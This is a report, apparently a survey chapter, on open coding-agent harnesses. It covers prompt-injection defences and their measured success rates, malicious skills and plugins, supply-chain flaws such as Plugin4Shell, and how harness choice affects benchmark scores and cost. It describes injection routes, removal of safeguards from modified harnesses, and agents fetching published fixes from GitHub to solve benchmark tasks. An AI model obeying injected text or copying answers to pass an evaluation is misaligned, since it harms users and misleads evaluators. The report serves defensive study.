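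Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on chance. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an attack got past their defence in 11 of 232 tasks. When they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack failed all 55 times, so the tasks were not reliably vulnerable. Likewise, an agent that resists a hostile instruction once may follow it the next time.

### Testing the defences

Joos and Pradel tested several defences against the same 85 injections. They also measured how well the agent worked with each defence when there was no attack.

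| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 71.5% | None |
| Fixed rules for tool calls | 5.9% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| A model scans the task description | 50.6% | 75.3% | None |
| A model scans each tool call | 0.0% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| A model compares each call with a plan | 34.1% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentBouncer, which checks system calls | 12.9% | 72.9% | 0.3% |

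Differences of a few points in the third column mean little. The scanner for task descriptions blocked nothing in the harmless runs, yet the agent solved 75.3 percent of the tasks with it and 71.5 percent without it. Joos and Pradel, who built AgentBouncer, had to adapt some competing tools to a shell-based agent, which may have put those tools at a disadvantage.

#### Markers and warnings

A harness can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This adds little overhead and loses no information. Hu and colleagues tested a similar warning, which described short messages from an untrusted source as background information only. It improved security on a subset of SWE-bench and worked best when combined with a detector.

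An attacker can imitate a marker. The fake contributor task in the public competition included forged tags that made it look like a system reminder. A harness can remove forged markers before it adds its own, but it can't force the model to respect them. General warnings may also do little to prevent attacks. When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to a set of ordinary skills, the share of runs in which Codex warned the user rose from 10.1 to 14.8 percent. Successful attacks fell from 25.5 to 22.3 percent, but that drop was within the margin of error. Some warnings came after the harmful code had already run.

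#### Pattern scanning

Scanning for known phrases works badly on GitHub because programmers often discuss prompt injection there. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and posts by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms.

Fixed rules for tool calls did much better against the injections in the table, but they also blocked a quarter of harmless calls. One rule blocked every use of Python, so the agent submitted mostly untested code. The rules were also written for the collection of attacks that the test drew on, so they would probably do worse against other kinds.

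Removing HTML comments is a simpler filter. With comments removed, none of the 43 real attacks succeeded against any of the five models in the replay. But this filter leaves visible text untouched and also removes useful messages. About two-thirds of the hidden AI-directed messages that Nakibly and Babo found came from projects coordinating their own agents. For example, OpenHands' projects use hidden text to tell contributors' agents not to edit the section in which a person vouches for the testing. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that the agent sees hidden text from the project's own members but not from outsiders. This would also protect agents that act on hidden approval notes, which anyone who can comment could otherwise forge.

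#### Model training

Companies can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to disregard them. Four of the five current models in the replay carried out none of the 43 attacks, which is the best evidence that such training helps. The evidence is indirect, because the study didn't compare the same model with and without the training.

When a model resists hostile instructions, it can also leave the legitimate task undone. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none in 16. An outsider could therefore add hostile text to an issue just to stop the agent from handling it. Hu and colleagues also note that trained models remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their text to the defence.

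#### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Some designs have one part of the agent read untrusted text without being able to act, and leave all actions to a separate part that can't read that text. This way, they don't rely on the model to recognize an attack.

When Hu and colleagues kept the two parts from communicating at all, no attacks succeeded, but the agent solved none of the 232 bug-fixing tasks. CaMeL, an earlier design, makes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. In Hu and colleagues' AgentDojo test, it stopped every attack but completed 30.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for the undefended agent. They allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual, and its developers reported about 35 percent. Planning ahead is especially awkward in programming, where the agent often has to see a test fail before it can choose its next step.

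Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, splits the work between two agents. An Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run commands, while a Safe Agent runs the commands but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can pass the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks first. Only an attack written with knowledge of the design succeeded, 4.7 percent of the time. Twin Agent solved 62.5 percent of the tasks, about the same as without the defence, but roughly doubled the cost of each task.

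Its main limit is that somebody has to decide in advance which text is untrusted. The SWE-bench test treated only the bug report as untrusted. The Safe Agent could read the repository and the output of its commands, so an instruction in a project file or an error message would have reached it directly. Treating the repository and command output as untrusted too would protect against more attacks, but the Safe Agent would then have to repair code it couldn't read.

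AgentBouncer checks what the agent's commands would do, because hostile text may still influence the agent. It intercepts each system call before the kernel carries it out. Fixed rules and saved decisions settle nearly all the calls, and a model judges the rest by how safe they are and how necessary they are for the task. Because it checks a command's effects, it can block a harmful deletion hidden in a tool that is described as only checking a patch. It added about 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

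Most of the attacks it missed were ambiguous steps, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The judging model also reads the task description, so an injection there can make an action look as though the user asked for it.

A project can reduce its dependence on all these defences by giving each agent less power. An agent that labels issues must be able to read them and add labels, but it usually doesn't need a shell or permission to change code. Nakibly and Babo also advise against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. In their replay, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instructions in four of the eight attacks meant to forge such a verdict or label, compared with four of the 19 meant to steal secrets.

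## Extensions, modified copies and the choice of model

An extension is text or code that the user installed or that came with the project. Harnesses tend to trust extensions more than web pages, which reach an agent only if it opens them. Open platforms also let people change the harness and connect almost any model, so two agents with the same name may behave quite differently.

### What outsiders can add

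| Extension | When it takes effect | Text or running code | Whose privileges it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | At the start of a session | Text | None of its own, but the agent acts on it with the user's |
| Skill | Name and description at the start, the rest when needed | Text, sometimes with scripts | The same as the agent's other commands |
| MCP server | Usually at the start of a session | A running program, plus descriptions of its tools | The user's if it runs locally; otherwise any login the user grants it |
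| Hook | At set moments, such as before each tool call | Code | The user's |
| Plugin | After installation, in each session | A bundle of the other kinds | The same as its parts |

Project instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md`, tell the agent how to build and test a project. They contain no code, but an agent that reads "run `setup.sh` first" may well run the script. Pi loads these files even if the user has told it not to trust the project.

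A skill is a folder with a file named `SKILL.md`. An invented one for the online shop might look like this:

```
---
name: shipping-rates
description: How to change the shop's shipping fees
---
Edit shop/fees.py, then run scripts/check_fees.py.
```

At first, the harness typically adds only the skill's name and description to the prompt. If the user asks for a new export rate, the model loads the instructions and can then run the script with its ordinary shell tool, so the approval policy and sandbox still apply. Barbaste and colleagues found that skills in Codex can also list MCP servers they depend on, which Codex installs automatically.

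An MCP server offers the agent new tools, such as one that looks up orders in a shop's database. Mistral Vibe applies the same permission rules to these tools as to its own. Those rules can stop the agent from calling a tool, but they don't control what a local server does between calls. The server's tool descriptions also go to the model, so text in them can act as a prompt injection. Hermes scans the descriptions for known attack text.

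Hooks are programs that the harness runs when certain events occur. A company might use one to block changes to its payment code. In Mistral Vibe, a hook can also rewrite the agent's request before the harness checks permissions. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of each session. Removing the infected package didn't necessarily remove the hook, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

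A plugin packages several of these parts so they can be installed together. Some platforms also use "plugin" to mean code that runs inside the harness. OpenCode's plugins can act before and after each tool call. Pi calls its equivalent "extensions", and they can rewrite the whole context or change the raw request sent to the model company. Hostile code of this kind could do harm directly, without having to persuade the model of anything.

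Of the eleven systems audited by Barbaste and colleagues, nine supported skills and eight supported MCP in July 2026. Aider and mini-SWE-agent supported neither. Pi supported skills but not MCP, because its developers reject MCP and recommend ordinary command-line programs with written instructions. These counts show what the software can load, not how many people use it.

The formats are also becoming interchangeable. Six of the nine systems look for skills in a shared folder named `.agents`, and both OpenHands and Codex can read plugins in Claude Code's format. This saves developers work, but a malicious skill or plugin written for one agent may also work in others.

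### From a marketplace listing to running code

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists plugins and says where to download each one. Suppose the shop's developer finds an invented plugin called `shop-deploy`, which publishes the website. There are several points at which someone could check it:

1. The developer adds the marketplace. Codex accepts marketplaces from GitHub, other Git addresses, local folders and direct links, as the release notes in GitClear's *Codex* (2026) explain. Almost anyone can set one up, so the developer should know who controls it. Since August, Codex can also search several catalogues at once, a feature described in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). This makes plugins easier to find, but probably also makes it easier to confuse two with similar names.
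2. The developer checks the publisher. A familiar name helps only if the same people still control the plugin's repository. The security company AIR counted 925 skills whose repositories outsiders had taken over, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*.
3. The harness or marketplace assigns a trust tier. Hermes has three tiers (built-in, trusted and community), scans skills before installing them and can quarantine suspicious ones.
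4. The harness downloads the files. If the catalogue specifies an exact version, the harness should confirm that it received that version.
5. The developer approves the installation. In Codex, the model itself can request a plugin, but a person has to agree. The request is most useful if it shows whether `shop-deploy` contains only instructions or also hooks and MCP servers.
6. The harness loads the plugin. Its instructions can now influence the model, and its programs can run.

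There may be little to contain a bad plugin. Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every component has all of the user's permissions. If the `shop-deploy` plugin includes a hook, the hook can read the developer's private keys, even though publishing a website might require only one password. A safer design would list the few files and network addresses each plugin may use and enforce the list with a sandbox.

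Automated scans can also be hard to interpret. The listing for skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026) has a medium-risk warning from the security company Snyk, partly because the skill describes how to install plugins from public sources. The concern is reasonable because those sources could contain hostile instructions. But a skill that explains plugins can hardly avoid mentioning public sources, and users can't tell from the warning whether anyone has tampered with this skill.

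An extension that was safe when first checked may not be safe after an update. Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins that specify neither a version nor a content hash, so a developer who reinstalls one gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. The Docker Sandboxes flaw was similar, because a later update could misuse the approval given to a harmless first version.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

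Marketplaces can guard against unwanted changes by pinning a plugin to one commit, a saved snapshot of its code. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from the commit's contents, so any change to the files produces a different hash. A reviewer can therefore inspect one commit and put its hash in the catalogue, and users should get exactly the files the reviewer saw.

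In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw in how four coding agents followed these pins. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they had received it. Git can interpret the same name in more than one way, so whoever controlled a plugin's repository could deliver different code. The agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

The agent should check which commit the downloaded files belong to and stop if it doesn't match the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. The check has to be in the agent because a marketplace can publish the correct hash but can't verify what arrives on the user's computer.

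| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

These details come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with public release records. The Codex changelog has an entry about verifying plugin commits, which supports AIR's description of the fault. The notes for the Claude Code release list nine changes but not the fix, so the evidence for that fix is AIR's statement that Anthropic confirmed it. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four makers and no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

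AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an attack needs no action from the victim. The attacker does need the victim to have a plugin installed, and needs control of that plugin's repository, whether through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of owner. Trent points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an update could make a plugin harmful after months of safe use. AIR's figure of "millions of agents affected" seems to count agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

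Even a properly checked pin shows only that the files are the same ones the reviewer saw. If the reviewer missed something harmful, every user gets it. The files can also contain instructions for the agent to download something else. In a demonstration by Prompt Security, a harmless-looking plugin contained a skill for managing libraries that made the agent install a malicious version of a common library. Pinning the plugin wouldn't have prevented this unless the library was pinned too.

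Pinning a plugin also delays security fixes until someone reviews and approves a newer version. The delay is usually worth accepting for a plugin that can run code on a developer's machine. A skill that only describes a company's writing style might not need the same care.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw and elsewhere

OpenClaw drew many of the early warnings about skills, partly because it can read a user's email, calendar and messages. In January 2026, security researchers at Cisco found that a third-party OpenClaw skill sent out data without the user's knowledge, and concluded that the skill repository lacked adequate vetting. Evidence from one skill shows that such an attack can work, but not how common such attacks are.

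Later that year, attackers placed many malicious skills on a marketplace in a campaign called ClawHavoc. According to Trent, the skills' instructions led agents to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could write most of the attack in ordinary prose, which scanners built to inspect code often miss.

Trent also reports two broader surveys of skills, with results that look very different:

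| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk's ToxicSkills | Skills with at least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
| A later study of nearly 100,000 skills | Skills confirmed as malicious | 157, or about 0.16% |

Most of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted. Snyk's critical issues included exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave in a file by accident. The later study counted only skills confirmed to be malicious, so it may have missed attacks that were well hidden or ambiguous. A user who installs a skill at random is probably much more likely to get a carelessly written one than a malicious one.

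Attackers don't choose at random, though. In the larger study, a single actor was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills and used a template to imitate known brands. The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of how many people they reach. AIR says its researchers planted one malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, while the 925 hijacked skills together affected 134,000.

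OpenClaw has had a related problem with plugins included in a project. Barbaste and colleagues found that it discovers plugins in the workspace folder and loads them while running. A March 2026 OpenClaw security advisory, listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers this automatic discovery. A developer who copies a project from the internet may not realize that it contains a plugin, so the harness should prompt for confirmation before loading it.

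The spring releases also moved OpenClaw's official plugins out of the main program into separate packages. This keeps the core smaller and lets users leave out plugins they don't need, but each package needs its own trustworthy updates. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made OpenClaw easier to install. The Register, a technology news site, noted that OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default and that the program stored passwords and API keys without encryption. A malicious skill could therefore still do a lot of damage on a computer with the default settings.

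### When the supplier is the weak point

Users also have to trust whoever distributes the agent. Many agents come as extensions for a code editor, and editors based on modified copies of VS Code often get their extensions from the Open VSX marketplace. The security company Koi found a flaw in the program that published updates there each night.

The program built each new extension by running its installation scripts and those of the libraries it depended on. During the build, those scripts could access a secret token that allowed its holder to publish or overwrite any extension in the marketplace. One hostile library could therefore have led to a fake update for a coding agent whose developers had done nothing wrong. Koi presents this as a possible attack. Building extensions in one job and publishing them in another, with the token available only to the second, would remove this particular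 danger.

An attacker can also use a working agent to reach other software. In September 2026, the security company Mandiant reported an intrusion in which an attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant. According to Trent, the assistant recommended a poisoned package, which stole access tokens and source code once installed. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories at the developer's company and poisoned one of the company's own packages.

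The developer in that case probably had little reason to doubt the recommendation. Allowing the agent to install only packages from a list the company has reviewed would help even when the agent has been compromised, provided something outside the agent enforces the list.

### Modified copies

Anyone can repair an open platform, which is an advantage over a closed program that its owner has abandoned. Google won't fix Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI, but the tool's licence lets other developers add the missing check and distribute their own version. That version helps only people who find it and have good reason to trust its maintainer. People who keep using Google's version remain exposed.

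A copy also inherits the original's faults. AISLE, a security company, found the same flaw in VS Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity editor. It let a malicious link in a project's change history run code without a warning. All three makers have since fixed it. Each copy may need its own repair for a flaw like this, and a small team may be slow to notice that the original has changed. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, so its developers would have reason to check whether they kept the code that handles plugin pins.

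People can also remove protections. Hermes reads its approval setting only once, at startup, so that a hostile skill can't change it later. Someone with the source code can delete this safeguard and the built-in blocks on catastrophic commands. Codex lets a company impose limits that employees can't loosen in their own settings, but an employee could build a copy that ignores them. A company that relies on such limits therefore has to control which program its staff install, or enforce the limits on the network as well.

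Ordinary users rarely need to change any code to remove checks, since even a closed product such as Claude Code lets them turn off permission checks. Closed code makes deliberate modification harder, but it does little to stop users from choosing that option. It also doesn't keep the design secret forever, as the leak of Claude Code's source showed.

### Choosing the model

Developers who can choose any model can keep confidential code on their own computers, avoid depending on one company and use a cheaper model for simple jobs. The choice also affects safety, because some models resist prompt injections better than others, even in the same harness.

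By default, OpenHands uses the agent's own model to rate the risk of its actions, so switching to a weaker model may produce an agent that makes more mistakes and is worse at recognizing which actions need approval. Using fixed rules or a separate, stronger model for the ratings would avoid the second problem. A harness's published safety results also apply mainly to the models its developers tested. Its performance results do too, because companies tune some models to particular harnesses.

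Where the model runs matters a lot for deliberate misuse. Someone who removes every check from an open harness but still uses a hosted model has to get past that model's training and the company's monitoring, and the company can close the account. With a local model, the user controls both the harness and the model, and no company sees the requests. Publishing the harness contributes less to this risk than it may seem, since a basic agent loop is short and easy to write. The availability of strong models without effective safeguards probably contributes more.

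### Are open platforms safer?

Open source makes a platform easier to study. Rombaut left Claude Code out of his comparison because its source wasn't public, and Barbaste and colleagues could include it only because the source had leaked. Open source also lets outsiders check fixes. For Plugin4Shell, anyone could find the relevant change in Codex's source, while Claude Code users had to rely on what Anthropic told the people who found the flaw.

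Open code still has to be reviewed by someone, however, and the makers of closed products can hire reviewers too. Plugin4Shell is a useful test because AIR reported the same fault to all four makers in June 2026. Anthropic released its fix for the closed Claude Code by 16 June. OpenAI fixed the open Codex before 7 August, when the following version came out. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI, although its code is open. These responses suggest that staffing and commercial plans mattered more than the licence, but four products are too few to establish a pattern.

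Counting published flaws wouldn't settle the question either, because a platform can have a longer list of known flaws if its developers are more willing to record them or if more people have looked. Kwon's *It's not a bug, it's spec* describes a weakness that let a prompt injection change the file listing a user's MCP servers, so that the harness would start a program the attacker chose. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to assign CVE numbers for their own tools, on the grounds that changing the file requires the user's permission. Other makers did assign numbers to flaws of the same kind.

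Misuse is harder still to compare. A company that hosts a model can detect some abuse and publish reports about it, but no company can do this when a person runs a modified harness with a local model. A higher number of known cases on closed platforms might therefore only reflect better monitoring. A fair comparison would also need the number of people using each platform, and public figures for open platforms are poor substitutes. OpenClaw's repository had 47,700 forks, or copies, on GitHub in March 2026, but that number doesn't show how many people run the copies or which safeguards those people have changed.

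## How much the platform changes results and cost

Liu and Han report that the Chinese company Zhipu AI advertised in August 2026 that its own harness scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. To tell whether the harness caused a gain like that, we need to know how much the score varies between runs of the same setup.

### Running the same agent again

Two runs of the same agent differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead it to a different fix. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A single combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

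Chance also produces larger gaps when a study compares many harnesses and reports the best against the worst. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good harnesses will differ by about 1.7 points on average, and the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses by about 4.1.

### Three harnesses and seven models

Liu and Han ran Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with seven models, leaving most settings at their defaults. They also repeated runs of every model without changing anything, as a baseline for comparison. Five models were rerun in all three harnesses.

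They dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a web service and divided the rest into the 45 hardest, which annotators had rated as more than an hour's work, and the remaining 447. All seven models attempted the hard tasks. The table shows how many each solved, with reruns after the commas.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
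| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

No harness led consistently. Averaged over the seven models, the three differences between harnesses were 0.4 to 1.5 points, all compatible with zero. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of the hard tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun, while swapping the model changed 26 percent.

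Forty-five tasks are too few to detect anything but a very large effect on one model. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time. The larger set, run with four of the models, can detect a difference of about 5 points 80 percent of the time. In eight of its twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, the 90 percent interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. The other four comparisons all involved OpenCode and one of the two Qwen models. For Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent, averaged over the four models, the interval ruled out a difference of more than 2 points.

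Results from a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

The same model gave similar results across harnesses on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

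### Where the harness did make a difference

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than those of the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. When Claude Code cut off a response at its limit, it prompted the model to continue, and nearly all of those sessions went on. OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue. Thirty-four of its runs ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed.

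Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts, which fits the explanation but could still be chance. Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue had an even less certain benefit.

OpenCode also had the largest lead in the study, 14 points over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The lead appeared in both runs, but it was the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, so the true effect is probably smaller. On the larger set, the same two platforms were less than 2 points apart.

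A model setting can matter more in one harness than in another. Turning off Qwen3.6's step of reasoning before answering lowered mini-SWE-agent's score on the hard tasks by 11 points. The other two harnesses' scores rose by 2 to 3 points, well within the range expected from chance.

### Agents that looked up the answer

All these results come from runs in which the agent couldn't browse the web. Liu and Han first allowed web access, then discarded those runs. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71 percent), the agent had fetched the project's published fix from GitHub. Agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445 trials.

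The DeepSeek and Qwen agents solved 96 percent of the tasks for which they fetched the fix and 71 percent of those for which they never used the network. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, but a harness with better search tools could still score higher in such a test just by finding more fixes.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, on the harder benchmark they were repairing. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

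Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the sandbox containers for many tasks still held the project's later history, including the fix the agent was asked to write. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.

### Tokens per solved task

Success rates don't account for how many tokens an agent uses. A common measure that does is tokens per solved task, which is the total tokens used on all tasks, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved.

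Suppose a harness uses 20 million tokens on 50 tasks and solves 25, or 800,000 tokens per solved task. The cost depends on how many tokens are billed at each price. If 18 million are cached input at $0.10 per million, 1.8 million are new input at $1 per million, and 0.2 million are output at $5 per million, the bill is $4.60, or about 18 cents per solved task.

A second harness solves as many tasks as the first with half the tokens, but costs a third more. It uses 10 million tokens, of which 6 million are cached, 3.6 million are new and 0.4 million are output. The total cost is $6.20, or about 25 cents per solved task.

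A harness that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of seven harnesses on office and programming tasks. With the model Kimi K3, Goose used about half as many tokens per task as Codex (about 153,000 versus 307,000) but cost more ($0.52 versus $0.35 per task).

#### The 40-fold gap

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured cost by running three open harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, for a total of 300 trials.

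| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses on the same model, and the uncertainty interval for the 8-point gap reached zero. But OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

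Most of that gap probably comes from a difference in how tokens were counted. Goose solved 24 tasks with Qwen, so its figure implies about 675,000 tokens over 50 runs. At an average of 18 turns per run, that is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. The model processes the whole prompt again at every turn, so 750 tokens is very unlikely to include everything it processed.

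Vats and Golev counted cached tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands, but Goose reported only a single total. They argue that the ratio is sound because it uses totals, but this is true only if the totals count the same things. Goose's total may leave out cached tokens or earlier calls.

Harness-Bench offers a partial check, because Yao and colleagues counted all the tokens passing through the model's interface. Across ten models, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose. The tasks and software versions were different, but none of these ratios is close to 40.

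Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, made a similar mistake and corrected it. The study compared a vendor's own harness with LangChain's Deep Agents on the same model. Some software includes cached tokens in its input count, and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's program added cached tokens to counts that already included them, so it recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, as 1,950.

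With corrected counts, Deep Agents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. These ratios replace the original 2.6 and 1.8, which Arjmandi withdrew. The Claude figure is still uncertain because 58 runs have no record of token use. Solve rates were nearly equal, with Anthropic's harness 1.25 points behind Deep Agents and OpenAI's 1.25 points ahead.

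#### Why one harness costs more

Liu and Han priced each kind of token separately and found that the cost gap between harnesses depends on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. A task solved with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending did not detectably improve the success rate.

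Part of the difference comes from the text a harness sends with every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens overall, because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

Newer versions of a platform can cost more without solving many more tasks. Liu and Han ran a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks. It solved 34, compared with 35 or 36 for the current release. The older release cost 44 percent as much to run, largely because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who studied 35 consecutive releases of one harness and found that token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

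### How runs fail

Two harnesses with the same score may leave the user with different problems. Vats and Golev sorted the harnesses' failures by cause. The table combines the results for both models, so each harness has 100 runs. Its counts of solved tasks are slightly lower than the success rates elsewhere in the paper imply.

| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
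| Reasoning failure | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Accepted a wrong solution | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Hung | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Infrastructure error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

OpenHands stands out most clearly because it often kept going until it reached a limit or accepted a plausible but wrong answer. A user would therefore have to check its work more carefully. Goose more often stopped when it was stuck.

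Vats and Golev could set a limit of 40 turns for the other two harnesses but not for OpenCode. Some of the timeouts they describe as typical of OpenCode would probably have counted as running out of turns under the same limit. OpenCode also had about ten times as many turns without an edit or a new command as Goose. Leaving aside runs that hit a time or turn limit, its failures look much like Goose's.

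Yao and colleagues traced some failures to particular design choices. In 38 of 237 runs they inspected with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compaction in a small harness called Nanobot replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had seen it. One agent then repeatedly read the same source code in small pieces and didn't begin its fix until its 46th request.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is useful for comparing harnesses because Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the original 731 tasks for faulty tests or instructions, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, once per task.

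| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 32 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7 percent and the harness for 0.3 percent. Dan and colleagues attribute most of the rest to differences between runs. But each combination of task, model and harness was run only once, so the rest also includes the effect of some models and harnesses being better at particular tasks.

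Even with a share of only 0.3 percent, the harness made a difference of 3 points in the average across the three models, which solved 92.2 percent of the tasks in Pi and 95.2 percent in OpenCode. Most of that gap comes from Inkling, which did 7.5 points worse in Pi than in OpenCode. The other two models solved over 95 percent of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have improved their results much.

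The harness had a larger effect on cost, at least for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

Dan and colleagues also found that, for all three models, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly double the odds of success, with the harness, programming language and length of the run held constant. Doubling the odds would raise a 90 percent success rate to about 95 percent. The tests may not have caused all of this difference, because agents may be more likely to run them when a project is easy to test or the fix is going well. Using a harness that requires a final test, as Hermes does, is an easy way to check how much the testing itself helps.

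### Evidence for larger effects

Other studies report much wider gaps. In Harness-Bench, the best and worst of seven harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart with nine of the ten models. With the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 65.1 and Goose 25.9, a gap of 39.2 points. These scores include partial credit, and each combination ran once.

Calls to missing tools explain part of Qwen's result. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call tools that Goose didn't have, nearly always one for reading a file. Other models used the shell instead. But these failed calls affected only 33 of 261 tasks. In other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the plan or files it needed.

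Zheng and colleagues tested seven general-purpose harnesses, including OpenClaw and Hermes, with three models on 350 bug fixes in eight programming languages. They ran every combination of harness and model three times, so random variation between runs can't easily explain their results. The best and worst harnesses were 10.2 points apart with two of the models and 24.3 points apart with the third, Qwen 3.6-flash. A compact harness called GenericAgent came last with every model. Without it and a modified copy of it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

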